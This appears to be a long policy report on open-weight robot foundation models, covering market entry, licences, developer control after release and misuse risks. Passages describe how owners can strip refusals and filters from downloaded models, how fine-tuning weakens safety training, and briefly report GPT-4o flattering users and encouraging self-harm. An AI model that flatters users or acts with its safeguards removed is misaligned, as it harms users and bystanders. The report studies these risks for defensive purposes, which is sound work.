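Investment may explain many of the new companies. A startup with $500 million can hire researchers, record its own data and train its own model, so its arrival is weak evidence that open weights help companies enter robotics. Investment also pays for robots that other builders later buy.

Hosted models offer another way into robotics, particularly for people who don't want to train anything. *WetRobo* (2026) describes a robot kit for biologists. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, writes and improves the robot's control program. Codex produced programs for lifting the lid of a Petri dish, opening a door and removing a cap.

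The researchers tried the cap task in two laboratories with the gripper and camera in different positions. A VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations from one laboratory worked there but failed in the other, while Codex succeeded in both. This was only one task, and a laboratory that uses Codex depends on OpenAI's service. But a group like the Cong Lab could now start automating its work without an open-weight robot model, which was much harder in 2024.

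Coding agents may also address Bill Smart's worry that newcomers spend time on problems the field solved long ago. Re-solving them adds a dataset to Hugging Face and perhaps a model, but gives robots no new ability. An agent that writes ordinary control code may apply a decades-old method without being asked, whereas a newcomer who downloads a VLA won't learn from it that the method exists.

Smart does not want the newcomers to leave. He says the tools are easier to use and the community is larger and more varied than when ROS began. "Anyone can make a robot move now," he says, and he is both happy and sad about that.

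### How to tell whether open weights caused entry

Cheap robot arms, LeRobot, open robot models and better hosted models all spread between 2024 and 2026, so growth in the number of people entering robotics is not enough to separate their effects. The relevant figure is how many people entered who would not have done so without open-weight models, and estimating it requires a comparison group.

MolmoAct 2's release offers one, because the model supports the SO-100 but would need new training for other hobby arms. Some of these, such as the Koch, cost a few hundred euros more and already worked with LeRobot. Researchers could count the new teams using each type of arm before and after 5 May 2026 and calculate

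D = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Here A₀ and A₁ are the monthly numbers of new teams using supported arms before and after the release, and B₀ and B₁ are the corresponding numbers for other arms. Suppose the number of new teams rose from 100 to 180 a month for supported arms and from 100 to 150 for the others. D would be 30, so the release would account for 30 of the 80 additional teams a month using supported arms.

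The estimate assumes both groups would otherwise have grown equally. Ai2 probably chose the SO-100 because it was already popular, so researchers would have to check whether both groups were growing at the same pace beforehand. Some people may also have bought an SO-100 instead of a Koch because of MolmoAct 2. These buyers would raise D without adding anyone to robotics.

Counting the teams that use open-weight models to build robots would require better records than downloads. Hugging Face tracks which published models derive from which others, and reports more than 113,000 based on Alibaba's Qwen family. A similar count for π0, GR00T and MolmoAct 2, grouped by person or company, would show how many had published a fine-tuned version. It would miss companies that keep their fine-tuned models private, so researchers would also have to ask robot makers which model they started from, what they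 would have used without it, and whether a customer was still paying for the robot a year later.

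## Why companies release robot models and on what terms

Most companies that publish robot models earn their money from something else, often something robot builders have to buy. Economists call two products complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. A free robot model is a complement to the chip that runs it, so a chip maker can profit from giving the model away.

### What the publishers gain

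Nvidia is the clearest example of a company whose free models can help sell its hardware. If a free model led 1,000 teams to buy an AGX Thor developer kit at the July price of $5,499, Nvidia would take in about $5.5 million, before the teams paid for time on its larger chips. Spencer Huang of Nvidia gives a less commercial reason in Snow's IEEE Spectrum article: "If you gate pre-training, the field just never grows." The two reasons are compatible, since growth in the field also brings more chip buyers.

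Builders can run open models on other companies' hardware, as Zhou and colleagues did when they timed π0 on an Intel card. But *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's documentation for its world models, states that the company designs or optimises its models for its own chips. A builder who chooses another chip may have to repeat some of that work.

Hugging Face benefits when more people use its site. In July 2026 Nvidia wrote that the two companies' work on LeRobot connects Nvidia's 3 million robotics developers with Hugging Face's 16 million AI builders. Hugging Face has also bought a robot maker, Pollen Robotics. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also gives a political reason. He told Snow that it is "a scary thought" for a few people in Silicon Valley to control the robots in people's homes. That argument is harder for him to make now that Nvidia, a Silicon Valley company, has agreed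 to buy Hugging Face.

Runway is new to robotics and needs developers to try its model. In its announcement of Praxis-1, Runway argues that American leadership in robotics requires American models to be more open, and that hardware makers should be able to inspect and adapt a model on their own terms. It also directs readers to its developer platform and invites companies planning a deployment to contact its robotics team. Runway can therefore give away the weights and still charge for help and hosting.

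Xiaomi sells phones, appliances and cars, and it could use a better robot model in its factories or in future products. In August 2026 it released Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a successor to Xiaomi-Robotics-0. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi pretrained the new model on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from UMI, a hand-held gripper that people use to record a task without a robot. That is about 140 times as much as Ai2 recorded with its YAM arms. The release includes code for fine-tuning and running the model, but TechNode does not mention the recordings. Competitors can use the model, but they may not be able to reproduce its pretraining.

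Alibaba rents out cloud computing, so it can earn money when developers adapt its Qwen models or its robot model, RynnBrain, on its servers. The Chinese government also has reasons to encourage such releases. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open models make AI cheaper for Chinese factories to use, and that the factories then produce data that can improve the next models. US export controls on chips do little to interrupt this cycle. The argument is plausible for factory equipment in general but weaker for humanoids, since few of them shipped to manufacturers in early 2026.

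Ai2 is a non-profit, so it does not have to recover the cost of MolmoAct 2 through sales and can publish its data and training code as well as the weights. Bill Smart, the Oregon State professor, points out that ROS also came largely from academics with no commercial stake, while the biggest contributors today are companies that want people to build on their platforms. He does not think this is necessarily bad, but wants builders to be aware of it.

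### Physical Intelligence's later models

Physical Intelligence sells neither chips nor devices, so it has less reason to give away its best work. It still released the code and weights of π0 on 4 February 2025. Physical Intelligence (2025) called the release an experiment, because it had developed the model for its own robots and did not expect every attempt to adapt it to succeed. The company hoped that outsiders would find new uses, send feedback and share larger datasets, which would help its own research. It released π0.5 in September 2025, according to a copy of the project's update log on AlphaNeural.

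Physical Intelligence had not released its later models by spring 2026. *openpi*, the project page for its published models, lists only π0, a variant called π0-FAST, and π0.5. A Chinese technical guide, *π₀.₇ (Pi-0.7) 训练范式与数据*, notes that π0.6, π*0.6 and π0.7 have no open implementation. The company introduced π0.7 in April 2026 and kept its weights private, although the model builds on the published weights of Google's Gemma 3, as The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports.

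Physical Intelligence gave π0.6 to selected partners. One of them, Weave, uses it to fold laundry in San Francisco. Another, Ultra, uses it to pack customers' orders. One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with people helping remotely when it got stuck. Physical Intelligence (2026) wants roboticists to use its models the way software developers use hosted language models, so that nobody has to build the whole system before starting on an application.

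This explains why the company wants to offer easy access, but not why the weights have to stay private. Money is a likely reason, since Physical Intelligence had no revenue in October 2026 and cannot charge people for a model they can download for free.

Data may be another reason. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the pretraining of π0.6, the robots missed 42% fewer grasps and needed 50% less human help per load of laundry. Someone who downloads π0.5 lacks the original robot data and can add recordings only by training the model further. Partners that share recordings get a better model, and Physical Intelligence gets data from working robots to improve a model that the partners do not own.

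### What the licences allow

A builder who downloads weights needs legal permission to use them, which the licence gives. Most licences for robot models allow commercial use, modification and resale, but on different conditions. The table's rows on Nvidia's Open Model License, Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* and Meta's Llama 2 licence are based on the licence texts. The other two rows are based on Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, which compares Apache 2.0, a common software licence, with OpenMDW-1.1, a newer licence that the Linux Foundation publishes for AI models.

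| Licence | Robot model | Commercial use | Modification and resale | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Praxis-1 | Yes | Yes | Keep the notices and state any changes; a patent lawsuit over the model ends the patent rights |
| NVIDIA Open Model License | GR00T N1.7 | Yes | Yes | Do not disable guardrails without a similar replacement; follow Nvidia's ethics terms; do not sue over patents or copyright in the model |
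| OpenMDW-1.1 | Cosmos 3 | Yes | Yes | Keep the licence and notices; do not sue over patents or copyright in the model, except in response to a lawsuit |
| Gemma terms | π0 and π0.5, through their backbone | Yes | Yes | Avoid the uses that Google prohibits; bind later users to the same limits |
| Llama 2 licence | OpenVLA, through its backbone | Yes, but the largest companies need Meta's permission | Yes | Follow Meta's use policy; do not use the model or its output to improve other language models |

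GR00T's users had to wait for clear permission to sell what they built. In *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, a developer asked whether they could fine-tune an earlier version for industrial robots. The code had an Apache 2.0 licence, but the weights had a separate one from Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) announced GR00T N1.7 in April and said that companies could now use the model in production.

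The user hrayo712 pointed out in *License not Apache 2.0 ?* that Nvidia's code page described N1.7 as available under Apache 2.0, while the page with the weights named the NVIDIA Open Model License. A company that read only the code page would miss the rule about guardrails. Nvidia has also called N1.7 the first open and commercially viable robot foundation model, although π0's terms had allowed commercial use more than a year earlier.

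A model can be licensed for commercial use without being ready for every job. Nvidia's *GR00T-H-N1.7* describes a version for surgical robots as ready for commercial use, but intended for research and algorithm development. To operate on patients with it, a company would have to do far more than comply with the licence.

Nvidia's terms are becoming looser. In May the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia would use OpenMDW-1.1 for future versions of Cosmos and GR00T. By August Nvidia had applied it to 19 models. OpenMDW has no rule about guardrails, no ethics terms and no equivalent of the older requirement to display "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos". Builders can comply more easily, but Nvidia gives up a legal ground for objecting if someone removes a safety feature.

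### Terms that come with the backbone

A robot model can also carry the licence of the model it started from. π0 and π0.5 contain Google's PaliGemma, so Physical Intelligence distributes its software with both an Apache 2.0 licence and the Gemma terms. *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, a conversion of π0 to another file format, includes both sets of terms. *pi05 full runpod*, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on simulated tasks, likewise comes with a notice that Google's terms still apply.

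Anyone who sells a robot with π0.5 on board is also distributing a modified version of Gemma, so the contract with the customer has to include Google's restrictions in a form the seller can enforce. A customer who resells the robot with the model still on it has to do the same. Apache 2.0 alone would require sellers to include only the licence, the notices and a statement of changes.

The Llama 2 licence restricts most robot companies less than it appears to. A company needs Meta's permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before the model's release (Fortune, 2023), so a startup that reached that number later would not need it. The licence's ban on improving other language models could matter more. If a company used OpenVLA's output to train a robot model with a Qwen backbone, lawyers could disagree about whether that robot model counts as a language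 model.

A robot model's backbone may itself be built on another company's model. According to Nvidia's documentation, its humanoid model GR00T N1.7 uses Cosmos-Reason2-2B, an Nvidia model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The American company's model therefore relies on weights that a Chinese company chose to publish.

### When the next version closes

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that governments should prefer open weights because no supplier can take away a model they already hold. In practice the same is true for a robot builder, whose downloaded copy will run for as long as the hardware does.

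Some licences give users less legal security. If a user breaks the Gemma terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user has to delete every copy of the model. Nvidia can change its Open Model License to comply with new laws or regulations, and users have to accept the new terms or stop using the model. Losing the licence would not stop a warehouse robot from working, but its owner would no longer have permission to run the model.

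No licence requires a company to make the next version of its model open. Builders who stay with an old model can keep using it but may fall behind. For example, π0.5 does much better than π0 on RoboLab-120, but builders who waited for π0.6 had no weights to download.

A developer can also publish the next version under stricter terms, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with its Kimi language models. The licence for Kimi K2, from July 2025, added one condition, that companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name in their product (Willison, 2026). The licence for Kimi K3, a year later, requires companies that resell the model as a cloud service to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud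 platform that resells models is already above it.

In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees conclude that China first made its models cheap to adopt and has now begun to charge those who depend on them. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

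K3's terms are evidence of that change, but they would affect few robot builders. The model's files total 1.56 TB, about 29 times the size of Praxis-1's weights, so no ordinary robot could run it onboard. A company that runs a model inside its own machines also isn't reselling it as a cloud service. The clause would matter to a business that used K3 to control other companies' robots over a network.

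Governments can also restrict access to models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones, according to Quartz (2026). There was no timetable, and the government might not adopt any limits. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) gives national security as one of the reasons.

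Broad limits would conflict with another Chinese policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The law firm Baker McKenzie expects a compromise in which Beijing keeps good-enough models open and restricts the most advanced ones. That might spare robotics, where developers tend to use small backbones with 2 to 4 billion weights. If Alibaba stopped publishing such models abroad, Nvidia could keep using the Qwen weights it already has, but it would have to choose another developer's model and repeat the robot training if it wanted a newer backbone.

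Builders can protect themselves by keeping their own demonstrations in a common format, so that they can fine-tune a different model if a developer changes its terms. The computing is cheap, but the builder also has to repeat the reliability tests, which can take thousands of attempts. Ultra already has an alternative because it has run both Physical Intelligence's models and Praxis-1 on its packing robots.

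## What a developer can control after releasing weights

A developer can't stop a model from running once someone has downloaded it. The developer can therefore do little if a builder uses the model dangerously or if the model turns out to have a fault.

### A hosted model and a downloaded one

Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a hosted model that plans a robot's task and leaves the movements to other software. The table compares a hosted model like this with a downloaded one such as π0.5.

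| Function | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | The developer trains the model to refuse and can add filters on its servers | The developer's training, plus any filter the owner chooses to run |
| Monitoring use | The developer can check the requests and images that reach its servers | The developer sees nothing unless someone reports it |
| Suspending a user | The developer closes the account | The developer can end the licence, but the copy still runs |
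| Correcting a fault | One update reaches every user | Each owner has to install the new version |
| Tracing a derivative | A hidden mark in the movements can expose a reseller | Comparing weights can show descent, if the developer can get a copy |

Google says in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* that ER 2's predecessor had become better at refusing plans that a robot cannot safely carry out, such as lifting more than its rated load. Filters for a hosted model run on the server, where users cannot reach them, but people who download a model can leave out its filters and remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the weights.

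Some robot models have hardly any safeguards to remove. *HazardArena* (2026) reports that π0, after fine-tuning on safe tasks only, succeeded at 36% of safe tasks and 33% of hazardous ones, so it barely distinguished between them. When the researchers added examples of refusing, its success rate on hazardous tasks fell to 4%, while its rate on safe tasks stayed at 36%. They also tried using a separate vision-language model to make the robot hold still before it did anything dangerous. Given images and text, Qwen3-VL-32B detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property. Both methods can help make a robot more careful, but only if its owner wants that.

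*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer of a hosted model can also find out who its customers are. After release, the developer's main means of control is the licence. A user who breaks the rule about guardrails in the NVIDIA Open Model License automatically loses the right to use the model, but to enforce this, Nvidia would first have to learn what had happened inside somebody else's robot and then go to court.

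### Tracing copies

A developer may want to prove that another company's robot runs on its model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, devised a hidden mark for this purpose. Models that use flow matching start each action chunk from random noise, z. The developer mixes in a second set of random numbers, r, which it generates from a secret key:

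z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βr

Here z′ is the noise the model uses, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the mark. Because (1 − β²) + β² = 1, the mixture has the same spread as ordinary noise, so an outsider sees nothing unusual. The developer records the suspect robot's movements, works backwards to the noise that would have produced them, and checks whether it resembles r.

In simulated tests of π0.5 and a world action model called LingBot-VA, 16 recorded attempts were enough to recognise the marked model every time, with a false alarm rate of 1%. But the mark is present only when the developer's software generates the random noise, so it can expose a company that secretly resells a hosted service or a sealed package, but not a company that runs downloaded weights with its own software.

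A developer can statistically compare the weights of two open models to judge whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues write that a single comparison takes little computation, but that mapping how models are related across a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also cannot handle models made by merging several others. And a company that puts a fine-tuned model into its robots doesn't need to upload the weights anywhere.

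### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer that hosts a model can release its weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. Taking the files off Hugging Face stops new downloads from that page, but people who already have copies can still use them and upload them elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

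Faults also spread from one model to the next. SigLIP, a Google network that turns images into numbers, is part of both OpenVLA and π0. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI* that weaknesses in shared image networks pass to every system built on them. Correcting such a weakness would require Google to publish a new version of SigLIP, the robot models' developers to retrain with it, and each builder to fine-tune again, though any of them could choose not to.

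A builder may have a good reason to refuse new weights, since adopting them means repeating the reliability tests. With a hosted model, the developer can replace the model overnight, leaving the robot running on one the builder hasn't tested.

### What a developer can do before release

Developers can do little after release, so most of the useful work comes before the first download. Casper and colleagues review the methods, as does *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework was published in November by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Both works are about general-purpose models, so their evidence applies to robots only by analogy.

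Few developers report using these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documents that accompanied ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025.

| Measure | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing a deliberately modified version | 1 of 10 |
| Training for resistance to tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing in stages | 0 of 10 |
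| Methods for tracing copies | 0 of 10 |

Some developers may have taken these measures without writing about them.

Only gpt-oss was tested in a modified version. Before release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared the result with other open and closed models. Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what someone could get a model to do, so Tse and colleagues want developers to base their decisions on the worst version an outsider could make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same position. A robot developer could run a comparable test in a simulator, though the result would apply only to the robot bodies simulated.

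Filtering the training data has the best evidence behind it. Users can't uncover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered model withstood thousands of steps of further training meant to teach it the missing knowledge. Filtering worked for whole fields of knowledge, such as the biology behind dangerous pathogens, but much less well for general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It also failed in a test on gpt-oss. A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when a user supplied a textbook.

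That last weakness matters a lot in robotics because nearly every builder supplies new material in the form of demonstrations. It is also hard for a developer to decide what to leave out. An arm uses much the same movement to slice bread as to cut a person, and a model trained without recordings of knives would be of little use in a kitchen. Casper and colleagues list abilities that can be both useful and harmful as an open problem for filtering.

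Tamper-resistance training is meant to make a model's safeguards survive later fine-tuning. Researchers who develop these methods often report that the safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. In other researchers' tests, the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps, and the longer-lasting ones tended to damage the model's general knowledge. Robot builders download open-weight models in order to fine-tune them, so a model that resisted all further training would be safer but nearly useless to them. The resistance has to block harmful training while allowing other training, and nobody has shown that this can be done for robot movements.

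Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training. A builder who fine-tunes a robot model to fold towels should therefore check afterwards that it still refuses the requests it refused before.

Releasing a model in stages gives a developer time to find problems while it can still decide not to publish the weights. The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three groups. Models whose risks are acceptable even after harmful modification can go straight to open release. Those in the middle should go first to selected researchers or approved users, or stay on a server while the developer evaluates them. The developer should hold back the most dangerous models. For GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access over a network,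 and published the weights last. This is a useful precedent, but Z.AI helped write the framework and is therefore describing its own conduct. It does not report what the partners found.

A developer can also give users part of the model and keep the rest on a server, but this works poorly for robots. MolmoAct 2 takes about ten flow-matching steps per chunk. If each step needed a 50-millisecond exchange with a server, the exchanges would take half of the one second the YAM arms allow.

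Documentation takes little effort and helps careful builders most. Google DeepMind (2026) gives a good example in its documentation for Gemini Robotics On-Device, although that model's weights are closed. The company reports that it measured collision rates, quality of motion and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, mainly on standing two-armed robots, and that risks from mobile robots and whole-body control are outside the model's scope. A builder who wanted to put the model in a walking robot would know that nobody had checked it for that use.

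### What the body adds

A developer who tests only the model misses what the robot's body adds to it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this embodiment gain, the improvement in capability from connecting a model to sensors and motors. Misreading an instruction, which leads a language model to write a wrong sentence, can lead a robot to break someone's wrist.

The size of the gain depends on hardware that the developer may never see. The energy of a moving arm is

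E = ½mv²

where m is the moving mass and v is its speed. If half a kilogram of a hobby arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, E is about 0.06 joules, roughly the energy of a grape dropped from table height on a generous estimate of the grape. If 50 kilograms of an industrial arm move at 2 metres per second, E is 100 joules, or 1,600 times as much. The weights could be almost identical.

Goemans and colleagues conclude that developers should work with hardware makers to learn how people will use a model, and that companies that build complete systems should take some of the responsibility. They concede that the relevant companies are hard to identify among so many. They also treat embodiment as a gain that may become important later, and do not measure it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which keeps its own robot models closed, but their argument applies to closed models too.

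### Limits outside the weights

People can also intervene in a robot at points that a chatbot doesn't have, such as the motor controller. A controller that limits force will apply that limit whatever command the model sends.

| Limit | Who controls it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Force and speed limits | The robot's maker, or the builder who assembled it | Someone changes the settings, or a gentle movement is still dangerous because the robot is holding a knife |
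| Emergency stop | Whoever can reach the button | Nobody is close enough, or the accident is over too quickly |
| Safety filter | The builder or owner who installs it | The cameras miss an obstacle, or the owner switches the filter off |
| Protected firmware | The maker, who decides which software the controller accepts | The maker's own software has a flaw, or the owner uses another controller |
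| Restricted flight zones | The drone's maker | The maker drops them, or the owner builds a drone without them |

A safety filter is a program between the model and the motors that alters dangerous movements. As *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains, engineers choose a function h of the robot's state, such as the distance between its body and the nearest obstacle, and the filter keeps h from falling below zero. A common rule is

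dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the distance changes and α is a constant that sets how cautious the filter is. With α at 2 per second, an arm 20 cm from someone's hand may approach at up to 40 cm per second. At 5 cm it may approach at only 10 cm per second, and at zero it may come no closer. Among the movements that satisfy the rule, the filter picks the one nearest to what the model proposed.

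*VLPSA* (2026) extends such a filter to the robot's whole body and anything it is holding. The filter requires no retraining, and the paper proves that, under certain conditions, the robot will avoid collisions, even with moving obstacles. The filter depends on a map of the surroundings. A more detailed map works better in cluttered spaces but takes longer to compute, and the map omits anyone the cameras miss.

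Filters can also interfere with the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a robot that spilled the contents of a bag while lifting it. One filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. Corrections can push a robot into positions its training never covered, where the model may do worse. *Intervention-Robust VLA* addressed this by recording more varied demonstrations.

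The clearest working example of limits outside a model is openpilot, comma.ai's free driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes with a neural network. A separate circuit board, the panda, passes the commands to the car and blocks any that exceed its limits. Pressing the brake pedal always returns control to the driver. According to comma.ai's *Safety*, the steering limits mean that openpilot needs at least 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. That is a steady acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, a quarter of gravity, and should leave an attentive driver time to react. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the company tells users they may change the neural network as they like, because none of this protection depends on it.

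But owners can also rewrite the code on the panda. comma.ai forbids modified versions from weakening the checks on steering or on the driver's attention, and it bans versions that do so, along with their users, from its servers. sunnypilot, another modified version, adopts the same rules in its *Prohibited Safety Modifications* and also bans offenders from its own channels. Apilot, which comma.ai lists as unsafe, is still available, though its page warns users that comma.ai will ban their device if it uploads data and that they are responsible for any accidents. A ban therefore deters only drivers who want comma.ai's online services.

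openpilot also has an advantage that most robots lack. Its designers can treat doing nothing as safe because a driver is there to take over. A humanoid that loses power halfway down a staircase falls on whoever is below.

A maker that controls a limit can also remove it, even if no user tampers with it. DJI, the drone company, introduced software in 2013 that kept its drones out of places such as airports and prisons. In January 2025, after similar changes in Europe, it replaced the American no-fly zones with warnings. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that the app now alerts the pilot but does not stop the flight, even over a nuclear power plant. DJI argued that operators bear the final responsibility and that regulators now have better ways to identify drones.

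A builder who also owns and assembles the hardware controls every limit in the table. The builder of an SO-101 or a 3we robot, for example, chooses the motors, installs the firmware and wires the stop button. These limits protect a careful builder very well against a model's mistakes, but they do not stop a builder who wants to cause harm, for instance by making a weapon. A weak motor is the only limit that such a builder cannot reprogram, and they can easily buy a stronger one.

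### Control for the owner

The owner gains some of the control that the developer loses. A household robot films bedrooms and medicine cabinets. If its model runs on the robot, the video can stay in the house, the robot works without an internet connection, and no company can switch the model off remotely. Tse and colleagues count privacy and offline use among the benefits of open weights.

A closed model can provide part of this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a model that runs on the robot without a network connection and can adapt to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples. But Google DeepMind offers it only to trusted testers, so the company still decides who can use it. For the first version, Google DeepMind (2025) used a hosted service to judge whether an instruction was safe. If an owner disconnects a robot running that version to keep its video private,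 the robot can no longer use this safety check.

A robot that runs an open-weight model can still send out data or allow remote access through its other software. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) documents a humanoid that kept sending sound, images and data on its surroundings and motors to outside servers without its owner's permission. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found an undisclosed remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, which may have exposed robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. The researchers could not tell whether Unitree had included the service deliberately or through careless programming.

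These faults were in the makers' own software, which outsiders managed to examine although it was closed. An owner who runs MolmoAct 2 on such a machine still has to wait for the manufacturer to repair that software. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Unitree said after a later disclosure that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon, while the security specialist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches complained that the company had ignored earlier reports.

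Inspection has found serious faults in open robot software too. In April 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in LeRobot that could let an intruder run programs on a robot's computer over a network. The Hacker News (2026) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Because the code was public, researchers were able to find the flaw, but thousands of people had already used the code by then.

Researchers have also found faults in models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair asked for an answer in words, and the other asked the model to point to something in an image, which is the kind of output a robot can act on. Refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the pointing requests, depending on the subject. Adding safety instructions did not close the gap.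 Fine-tuning the models worked better, and the researchers studied the models' internal signals to see what had changed, which requires access to the weights.

But they found the fault by testing the models' behaviour, and nobody can yet predict from a robot model's weights what it will do in an unfamiliar kitchen. Outsiders also can't confirm from the weights how a developer trained a large model. Cryptographic proofs could show this in principle, but Casper and colleagues say the proofs need far too much computing for large models.

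Training data is easier to inspect when the developer publishes it. If an arm running MolmoAct 2 keeps stopping for no apparent reason, its owner can search the recordings for demonstrators who paused at the same point. The owner of an arm running π0.5 can't do this because that model's training recordings haven't been published.

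## Weapons and other harmful uses of open robot models

Published code, data and weights can help an owner find out why a robot arm keeps stopping, and can also help an armed group build a weapon. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that openness lowers the barriers for both. Ludovic Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin studies autonomous weapons at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

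Righetti and Boulanin compare robotics with other dangerous fields. Only a few well-resourced actors, such as states, can produce nuclear or biological weapons, but any motivated group can assemble a mobile weapon from open designs and parts on general sale. Yet biologists face more checks on what they publish. The websites bioRxiv and medRxiv screen new papers for dangerous material before posting them, while roboticists can upload software without assessing its risks. Righetti and Boulanin want roboticists to write their own guidance and keep sharing their work, and they call indiscriminate closure "a very damaging response".

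In a shorter version for IEEE Spectrum, they add that misuse of open robotics is probably more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological research, because it takes fewer resources. This comparison covers only likelihood. An armed drone might kill several people, while an engineered pathogen might kill millions, so biological research could still deserve stricter rules.

### Open software in military drones

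Armies and armed groups already use open software. ROS began as a civilian project and now has a military version, ROS-M. Ukrainian drone makers widely use Betaflight, free flight-control software, in small drones that explode on impact. The Islamic State group has used commercial drones and free ground-control software for almost a decade. Both the American and the Chinese military reportedly use Meta's Llama models.

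These examples all come from Righetti and Boulanin, and none involves a robot foundation model. Betaflight, for example, only turns a pilot's commands into motor speeds, and Llama was not trained to move a robot. Righetti and Boulanin also point out that not every military use is a misuse. Many people admire the Ukrainian soldiers who adapted civilian drones to defend their country.

The examples show that people use open software in ways its developers never planned, but they are weaker evidence that openness determined who could build drones. Righetti and Boulanin say the main reason was that commercial drones had become affordable, and a drone maker without Betaflight could have used other flight software.

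### Models that work on many machines

Robot foundation models are more general than this older software. Righetti and Boulanin warn that as models work across more robot bodies and sensors, they become more "misuse-ready", because a person with bad intentions has less engineering left to do. Readiness also depends on how mature the work is, how its developers distribute it and how much expertise it takes to use. Finished flight software, for example, is much easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. Someone could also cause harm with an open surgical robot, but drone software could do so on a larger scale because drones can travel.

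By these criteria, MolmoAct 2 looks fairly easy to misuse, because it is fully open and works with LeRobot. But it needs new demonstrations to work on any machine other than its three arm setups, and it usually fails in unfamiliar rooms. The warning is therefore more convincing for later models than for this one.

Low reliability offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker may need only one success, whereas a factory needs nearly every attempt to succeed. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

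### Harms other than weapons

Weapons are only one of the risks. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks of AI-controlled machines into four groups. The paper covers both open and closed models, so the last column of this table is an inference about what publishing the weights could change.

| Group | Examples of harm | Possible effect of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate attacks, accidents | Users can remove refusals; outsiders can test the model and find faults |
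| Informational | Surveillance, false information | Owners can keep recordings at home; no developer can see what they do with them |
| Economic | Lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power | More companies can use capable robots, but jobs may disappear sooner |
| Social | Bias, unclear responsibility, unhealthy attachment | Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties have changed the model |

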